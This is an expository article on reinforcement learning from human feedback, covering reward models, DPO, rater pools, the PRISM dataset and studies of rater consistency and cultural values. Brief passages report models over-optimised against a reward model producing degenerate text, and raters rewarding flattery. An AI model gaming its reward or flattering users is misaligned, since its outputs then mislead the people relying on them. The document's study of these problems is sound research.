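# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the limits of preference data for capturing cultural priorities

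## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. For a language model, the judgments are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to build a scoring model, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method took its modern form in 2017, in experiments on Atari games, and became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT this way.

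Researchers have asked whose values language models express, because the models answer questions from nearly everywhere but are trained on particular people's choices between responses. Many have studied this by giving the models questions from international opinion surveys. Whether those choices or the survey questions can show what a community cares about most depends on exactly what each records.

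### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a base model with a trained assistant. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

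The question-and-answer format comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good example answers and train the base model to imitate the answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to be minimised as $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the example answer $y$ after the question $x$. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed only about 10,000 examples for this step. But each example shows only one acceptable answer, so the model gets no information about which of several acceptable answers is better.

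Comparisons show which answers people prefer, even for tasks with no answer key. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. Hardly anyone could write a formula for the better poem, but most readers can pick one. Judging is also easier than writing, for both people and machines. So developers have the fine-tuned model produce two answers to a prompt and ask a person, called a rater, to choose between them. Some early projects also let raters mark how strongly they preferred the winner on an eight-point scale, but then discarded those ratings. Each row of the resulting preference data contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The chosen answer is only the better of the two in the rater's judgment, so it may still be incorrect or bad.

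### Turning picks into a score

No rater could judge every answer that a model writes during training, so a reward model stands in for the raters. Developers usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned model and add a small output layer that gives a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. They fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

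$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that a rater prefers A. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters should pick A about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

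Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from people's picks. For each comparison, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, which leads to a larger correction.

The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and a rater who finds both answers offensive cannot record that in a bare comparison. The score also doesn't show how raters disagree. A fitted gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% majority for A, which can come from raters who all lean mildly towards A or from a pool in which nearly three quarters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B.

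### Optimisation on a leash

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers do not simply maximise the score, however. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

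The first term is the average reward for the answers $y$ that the model $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, usually the fine-tuned one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the new model's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new one often writes answers that the old one would rarely have written. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

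The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human raters. A language model trained too hard to raise its score starts to produce text that no rater would have chosen. Lambert gives the examples of repeated phrases, sudden switches of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

The penalty also affects how much of a minority taste survives, which is easy to miss. The objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates:

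$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained model at $\beta = 1$ gives them in the ratio 73 to 27, matching the split among raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and the less popular answer almost disappears. The trained model's probabilities also scale with the starting model's. At $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward makes an answer only 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals, so an answer that the starting model almost never gave stays rare even if raters like it. The engineers who set $\beta$ therefore partly decide, without consulting the raters, how often the model gives the answer that 27% of them preferred.

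*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that rearranges the exact solution to express the reward of an answer as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same preference data, so the same questions about what the data mean remain.

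### Preferences, stated values and priorities

Suppose a user writes that their father wants them to come home and run the family shop, but they have a job offer abroad. One answer advises them to talk to their father before accepting, and the other advises them to accept and tell him afterwards. Two raters pick the first answer, and the dataset records their picks as identical rows even though their reasons differ. One believes that a child owes a parent a say in such a decision, while the other believes that the father has no claim here but that nobody should sign a contract in a hurry.

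Those rows record only a preference between answers. A stated value is something a person endorses when asked, whether or not it guides what they do. Both raters might well say, if asked, that respect for parents and independence both matter. A cultural priority is the weight that members of a community give to one value, or one part of their culture, relative to others, such as how far respect for parents outweighs independence when a person cannot have both. Two communities can endorse the same values and still weight them very differently.

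In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) quantified cultural priorities. They took free-text replies from people in nine countries about what they considered most important in their culture, sorted the replies into categories and computed each category's share. Cuisine made up 14% of the labels for France and 1% for India. A dataset of chosen and rejected answers contains no comparable figures, and nobody could derive such figures from it without knowing why the raters chose as they did.

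Lambert complains that papers on RLHF use the word "value" in both a technical and a moral sense without always separating the two. In reinforcement learning, the term means a numerical estimate of future reward. Researchers who ask about culture are concerned only with the moral sense.

### Stated or revealed?

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues write that much of current alignment research centres on "stated values" through RLHF. They do not argue for this claim, but it is easy to support. A rater's comparison resembles a survey reply in some respects. The rater answers a question someone else has asked, often under instructions that name values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and does not have to rely on the winning answer.

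An economist might well classify raters' comparisons as revealed preferences. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, infers what people want from what they choose and ignores what they profess. A rater chooses between two concrete texts and need not name any value or even have one in mind. These choices can also depart from professed standards. Raters reward flattery, for example, which Lambert traces to human tendencies that labelling criteria often do not cover. Someone who would tell an interviewer that honesty matters more than pleasantness may still click on the pleasant answer. Bhatia and colleagues also appeal to revealed preference, but they use it to infer a *model's* values from the positions expressed in its answers.

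Neither label fits paid rating very well. A paid rater, unlike Samuelson's consumer, doesn't spend their own money or take the goods home. The revealed-preference reading is more convincing when a chatbot user chooses between two answers to their own question, since they have some use for the better one. Even then, the preference may not have existed before the question came up, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues from psychological research.

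It also matters whose view the rater is trying to express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, give *evidence* about facts or about what their community thinks, or hold some *authority* to decide as representatives of the public. The wording of the task pushes them towards one role or another. Raters are prompted to guess what their employer wants by "Which best fits company policy?", to guess what their community thinks by "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", and to decide for themselves by "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

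Developers have differed on whose preferences raters should express. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. In the same year, Anthropic's team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne finds that many instructions leave the matter open, so one dataset can mix raters' personal taste with their guesses about the company and society. If a rater has faithfully reproduced a Californian company's view of a family quarrel, that comparison is evidence about the company rather than the rater's culture.

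### Two instruments from the social sciences

The World Values Survey is an international research programme that began in 1981 and was long led by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. It interviews national samples of adults in successive waves; the seventh, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than 60 countries. Interviewers ask how important family, work, religion and politics are in the respondent's life, whether most people can be trusted, and how far acts such as divorce are justifiable. Most questions ask about one value at a time, so a respondent can call family, work and religion all "very important". A few questions force a choice, and the answers to these come closer to showing priorities. For example, one lists eleven qualities that children might learn at home, such as obedience and imagination, and lets the respondent name no more than five.

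Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values, which he set out in 1992 and tested in many countries, describes ten values that people everywhere find worth pursuing: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values, such as tradition and stimulation, tend to conflict. According to the theory, people in every society recognise all ten but rank them differently. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. This corrects for a general habit of rating everything highly and leaves the relative weight of each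 value.

### Feedback that does not come from raters

Since Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022, some developers have trained models on written principles as well as human comparisons. In the original procedure, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and developers use the rewritten answers for fine-tuning. A model, rather than a human rater, then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers train the reward model on those choices. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a more recent and much longer statement of principles. In the accompanying blog post, *Claude's new constitution*, the company reports using the text at various stages of training and having Claude write training data from it, including rankings of possible responses. Coyne argues that the people who choose the principles put their own preferences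 into them, while the model's understanding of a word such as "harmful" comes from its training text. Some projects have let members of the public help write the principles.

AI feedback, where a model supplies the judgments, does not need a constitution. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent but systematically biased. The claim that human data have little bias is doubtful for cultural questions, because raters drawn from a few countries can also lean in a consistent direction. How much of the feedback used to train the newest models comes from people and how much from AI is not public.

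For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace judgments with a program that checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. After the base stage, DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, mostly with rewards from such checks, though the last stage also used preference reward models for general requests. These checks don't work for the question about the father and the shop, because it has no answer key.

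Rubrics are meant to address part of this problem. A model or a person writes a checklist for one prompt, and another model grades answers against it. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that requests five mysterious ancient artefacts for a museum exhibition, and it requires each artefact to come from a different culture. A grading model can confirm that an answer includes five cultures, but no item on the checklist concerns whether people from those cultures would have picked the same objects.

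## Who the raters are and how their backgrounds change the ratings

Developers usually hire raters as contractors, through online labour platforms or firms that supply data workers. The best-known descriptions of rater pools come from papers that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in 2022 on how they had trained an assistant. Both pools were small, and neither company tried to sample a population.

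### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the raters for InstructGPT, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked for this list because it said it could not legally hire by demographic group.

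Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. The published nationality percentages correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About 90% of respondents had a degree and three quarters were under 35. The 53% who called their ethnicity Southeast Asian probably include some of the Bangladeshis, because the results list no South Asian category. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training, misreports that 53% as the share of the team in Southeast Asia.

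Americans were therefore a minority of those who replied. Still, we may learn little about Bangladesh from a Bangladeshi contractor's rankings in this dataset. The contractor had passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers, followed their written instructions and asked them about unclear cases in a shared chat room. At least 96% of the prompts were in English. Most came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers also wrote the rule that raters should be sensitive to other countries in the final evaluations, for instance by not taking "football" to mean American football.

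The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so the test did not obviously make raters more alike. Two people picking at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, two chosen at random would agree about 73% of the time. The rate would be about the same if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, which would leave more than half of the pairs with no majority preference. OpenAI could not tell these cases apart for most of its data because, to save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons.

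### Anthropic's first raters

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relied mainly on US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hired some others on Upwork. They had also tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce, but found lower quality in spot-checks, which they say were not a systematic study. In earlier work at OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 of their raters and found them more likely to be White and American.

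When Anthropic looked for its most prolific workers, it found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It then chose its regular raters, eventually about 30, by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers conjectured that people who write well also judge well. Of the 28 regular raters who filled in a demographic survey, 68% were White and 71% had a degree, compared with 82% and 64% of 115 other workers. The published results include sexual orientation and disability, but not nationality, religion or politics.

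Anthropic's researchers agreed with these raters only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. OpenAI's 73% measures how often raters agreed with each other, so the two figures are not comparable. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not drop raters for disagreeing with its staff, but it did tell them that the assistant should always be "polite and friendly" and should help as a friend or an expert would. People from different countries can follow that instruction and still pick different answers, because bluntness that seems friendly in one country can seem rude in another. Since most of the raters were American, the model probably learned American manners without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should.

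### What developers disclose now

Much less is public about later pools. In August 2025, *Decoding Alignment* found no further information on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared raters for GPT-4 and the models after it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, likewise find little transparency about how model providers collect and use feedback. Coyne adds that technical reports that do describe such choices often give only part of the reasoning, or none. Today's pools may be as narrow as those of 2022 or much broader, but outsiders cannot check.

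One argument that the raters are a broader group is that ordinary users now rate answers too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) counts 193 countries whose ChatGPT users can give feedback, and sees a significant improvement in diversity. But the feedback may not come evenly from those countries, and OpenAI may not give it as much weight in training as its contractors' judgments.

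Critics call the result "the tyranny of the crowd worker". Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues explain in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024) that the phrase covers both the people who rate and the people who write the rating guidelines. For InstructGPT, the guideline writers had more power because they chose the raters and answered their questions.

### PRISM: feedback with the raters' profiles attached

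*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a public dataset that links every judgment to a description of the person who made it. In late 2023 the team paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and score the answers. All the participants spoke English and came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender were available only for the UK and the US, with at least 300 people in each. For the rest of the world the team ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each region a similar share because Prolific's workforce is concentrated in Europe and North America.

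In an opening survey, participants described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model, and marked on a slider how important they found qualities such as factuality and creativity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed the instructions. Participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree on. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued with the highest-rated model for at least one more turn, and then rated the reasons for their choice and commented on the whole conversation. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so PRISM comes closer than either company's data to recording participants' own taste.

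Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model's alignment with values matters. The average rating was 54, with scores spread widely on both sides. Participants' survey answers corresponded only weakly to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topics, models or task design might account for this.

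PRISM has obvious limits as a sample of the world, as its creators acknowledge. Its participants lean White, Western and educated, and its two census-matched samples add weight to the UK and the US, which AI research already over-represents. Even those samples departed somewhat from recent census figures. None of the samples from other countries is presented as nationally representative. People who read English comfortably and earn money on Prolific may differ from their neighbours in the same attitudes that a study of culture is meant to measure.

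PRISM participants also rated answers to their own questions. That makes the conversations realistic, but it complicates comparisons between groups. If people in two countries score the models differently, they may have different tastes or have asked about different things.

### The same answers, rated by different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided this problem by drawing every rater's exchanges at random from the same pool of 1,761. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, of whom 563 lived in the US, 525 lived in Germany and 7 did not say. Each person read five exchanges, in English or in German translation, and gave each one five ratings, for a total of 27,375. The ratings recorded, on a five-point scale, how much the person agreed that the answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and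 open, stereotypical about gender, and helpful.

All the exchanges concerned gender. The team took prompts from existing tests of harmful and biased output, kept those with gender-related keywords, and had an uncensored model answer them. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The team told the model to write some answers as someone who believes in patriarchy and others as an empathetic person. These results may not apply to advice about parents, money or religion.

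The paper reports group differences as percentage changes in odds, which are easy to misread as changes in probability. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, with age, country, politics and ethnicity held constant. If a woman had an even chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'. The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but that is the figure for sensitivity. These differences would raise an even chance to about 59% and 56%, respectively. Men also saw less stereotyping than women, and participants aged 51 to 60 found the answers less helpful than the youngest group did.

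These differences are modest, and some may be flukes. The analysis estimates 70 effects, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Seven passed, four of them at the 0.1% level or better. The two results for conservatives are among the weaker ones.

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, although gender, politics and ethnicity each predicted some ratings. This is weak evidence that nationality doesn't matter, because the study compares only two countries, both rich and Western, on one subject.

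Raters within each group also disagreed considerably. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, while researchers who code texts usually want at least 0.67. Knowing that a rater is a conservative, or a woman, therefore doesn't help a developer much in predicting how that person will rate a particular answer.

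### What the ratings did to the models

The team then used DPO to train seven small open models on the ratings, to see whether the group differences would appear in the models' answers. Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' emotional awareness ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity.

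The raters' group therefore has a small effect on the model, but this doesn't show that White or liberal raters make models better at recognising emotion. Black and conservative participants had judged the original answers more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, so they presumably wanted less changed. GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting models less aware, but its scores could reflect an idea of emotional awareness closer to that of White liberals. Two human experts checked its ratings on 50 answers and agreed 85% of the time, but nobody asked the groups which of the trained models they preferred.

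Another experiment tested ways of handling disagreement between raters, which occurred in about 85% of cases where several people had rated the same exchange. The team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version. Compared with no training, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and using one randomly chosen rater by 0.146. Keeping only the exchanges on which everyone agreed left far fewer examples and lowered toxicity by only 0.039.

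Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works about 53% better than majority vote, and that developers should treat disagreement as information rather than noise. Their results support the case against majority voting, but they are weaker evidence that minority views need to be preserved separately, because averaging did about as well as keeping all the ratings, and an average also hides who disagreed. The information lost in a majority vote may mostly be how strongly raters feel. Suppose three people are asked whether an answer is toxic, and two disagree while the third strongly agrees. The majority label is "disagree", but the average is "neutral", so the third person's rating still affects the result. Consistent with this, reducing the five-point scale to a yes-or-no judgment also weakened training, from 0.242 to 0.198.

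Both of these technical choices changed toxicity more than swapping men's ratings for women's did, and the choice of algorithm changed it even more. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020. Even if a developer recruits a carefully balanced pool of raters, later steps that look purely technical can remove much of the pool's influence.

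### What sample each role requires

Whether 40 contractors are enough depends on their role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold authority on the public's behalf, and Coyne derives a different sample for each role. The evidence role needs two kinds of sample, because evidence about facts and evidence about a community's opinions call for different people.

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | Is agreement among raters a sign of quality? |
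|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, as is agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | No |
| Authority on behalf of the public | A random, representative sample | No |

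Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row. On that reading, OpenAI was right to screen contractors for agreement with its researchers, and their nationalities hardly matter. But asking applicants which cultural groups they understood was inconsistent, because it treated them as independent sources of evidence. In Coyne's view, Anthropic's first pool of raters did serve as a source of evidence, because the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with the regular raters over Slack, which mixed the researchers' opinions into the evidence.

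Coyne argues that raters cannot claim to speak for the public if a developer chose them because they agree with it. A company that presents such raters as the public's representatives may appear to have handed over some responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it. For the raters to have real authority, the company would have to accept their decisions even when it thinks they are wrong.

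Coyne distinguishes a *diverse* rater pool, which contains people from many groups, from a *representative* one, which contains them in roughly the proportions of the population. Calls for more varied raters often confuse the two. Diversity may be enough for spotting harms, since a few members of a group can notice an insult that outsiders miss. InstructGPT's four Filipino raters could have noticed insults to Filipinos, but they could not have shown what share of Filipinos put respect for parents before independence. Even a random sample of 300 people, PRISM's minimum for the UK and the US, leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points on an evenly divided question. The weak agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups is not a defect when the aim is representation, because the spread of opinion is part of what the sample should show.

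It is not always clear which role a question calls for. Coyne would let developers decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, as a matter of house style, but would consult the community on whether a tone is culturally appropriate. These can be the same question, since a company might choose a cheerful, informal style that some of its users would find offensive in a reply to someone who is bereaved.

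A representative sample also has to represent a particular population, and there is no obvious choice for a model with users in most countries. If raters mirrored the world's population, more than a third would come from India and China and fewer than one in a hundred from Britain. If every country had the same number of raters, Uruguay would have as much influence on the ratings as India. On questions where opinion differs between countries, the choice between these two samples could determine which answer the model learns to prefer.

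## What one comparison records about a rater's values

Recruiting the right people only helps if their judgments contain the information a developer wants. The dataset stores the same row whether a rater who clicks on the left-hand answer has no real preference, likes its clear layout, or thinks both answers miss what matters and settles for the less bad one.

### Is there a preference behind the click?

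In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question again months later. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later added that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Some choose A over B directly but give B the higher score on a numerical scale, which complicates RLHF because the field collects both choices and scores.

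Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to raters. They distinguish four things that can lie behind a response:

| Response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | Large swings when the same item comes up again | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together from whatever stands out at that moment | A different answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
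| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | High scores for obvious failures, or choices that depend on the order of the answers | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Stability over time and across wordings, and agreement with the person's related answers | Train on it |

In the basic test, a developer shows the rater some comparisons twice, well apart, and computes the share on which the rater makes the same choice both times. A rater who repeats only half of their choices is no more consistent than someone choosing at random. Other tests change the wording, swap the order of the two answers, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on several items that concern the same value. Most preference datasets allow none of these tests, because raters rarely see an item twice. Ghafouri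 and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

### How often raters contradict themselves

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same participant had rated. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But a participant can score two different answers differently without contradiction, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model.

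The paper's more striking figure is that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a far larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, most of which are probably competing replies to the same opening message. Participants had good reason to score those replies differently.

The 44 strict repeats are better evidence. The researchers read each and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model; a reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive. A reply that repeated the user's sentence got 47 once and 1 another time.

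These labels depend on which preferences the researchers could imagine. They classed every swing in the scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. But participants scored replies side by side, so a standard greeting might look good next to a clumsy one and dull next to a witty one. Only four of the 44 cases had moral or political content, too few to show how stable people's judgments are on subjects where culture matters.

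PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100, can be used to test whether wording affects ratings. It includes three pairs of requests that a researcher judged to be equivalent. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

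### What instability does to the totals

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether unstable raters change the overall verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of requests drawn at random from all the requests that person rated. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the person's scores, which the researchers took as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half's.

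The abstract presents those 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but they are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a request above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to add the two counts. Filtering out the less consistent raters would flip only the 17, or about 11%.

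That would still be a lot of safety labels, but the ratio probably doesn't measure inconsistency. A rater who considers anything about self-harm dangerous gives uniformly high scores within that theme and gets a low ratio. A rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods gives more varied scores, with a lower average, and gets a high ratio. The second rater is then counted as inconsistent even though their judgments are stable. The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore partly reflect two sincere ways of judging harm.

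### Do weak signals average out?

Even an unstable choice can carry information. The Bradley-Terry model represents a preference as a probability, so a person who would choose A three times out of four has a weak preference that training can use. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model cannot be used to identify responses with no preference behind them, or variation that depends on the wording or the order of the answers.

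Pure guessing does limited damage. Suppose that 80% of the people who have a view prefer A, but 30% of raters have no view and choose at random. A then wins 71% of comparisons instead of 80%, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.90. A still comes out ahead, but by too small a margin. The margin matters when studying cultural priorities, because a community whose raters guessed more often would seem to care less about the value in question. In PluriHarms, ethnicity, age, politics and the importance of religion barely predicted who had a high ratio. That is mildly reassuring, but the analysis covered 97 people and did not compare countries.

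Sensitivity to wording is the more serious problem because adding raters does not remove it. The average harm score for the reactor request was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting raters on these grounds improves the reward model.

### When "helpful" means different things

Raters can pass every consistency test and still judge responses by different criteria. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each applies their own meaning consistently, so repeating the items doesn't reveal the difference.

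Psychologists who design questionnaires call the missing condition measurement invariance. A question has it when people with the same underlying attitude are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{attitude}, \text{group}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{attitude})$$

Suppose people in two countries value comfort and information equally, but the usual translation of "helpful" suggests comfort in one language and information in the other. If a developer asks which reply to a bereaved user is more helpful, the two groups will pick different replies, and the developer will mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in values. Groups with different values can also pick the same reply because they read the question differently, which hides the difference in their values.

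In the Global AI Dialogues, a 2025 study described by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan broadly agreed that AI should be accessible. When discussing education, the Nigerian participants took accessibility to mean output quality, while the German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation.

Researchers can detect differences in how groups interpret a question by comparing people from each group who answer a set of related questions alike. If they still diverge on one question, it probably means something different to each group. This statistical method needs each rater's answers to several questions about the same value and a record of the rater's background, and few preference datasets have both. Interviews about how people understood the task also help. If people disagree about values, a developer might give them different models, but if they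 read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. Asking only which answer is better avoids the ambiguous word, but then each rater chooses a criterion without reporting it.

### Is the preference about values?

A rater may hold a firm and stable preference for reasons that have little to do with values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, looked for such reasons in PRISM. They used only the conversations that participants had begun on a personally important or controversial subject, where values should matter most. They then had a language model sort the participants' written feedback by the reasons it gave. A comment could contain several reasons or none. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of comments, factuality in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4%, diversity in 11.7%, and agreement with the participant's values in only 11.4%.

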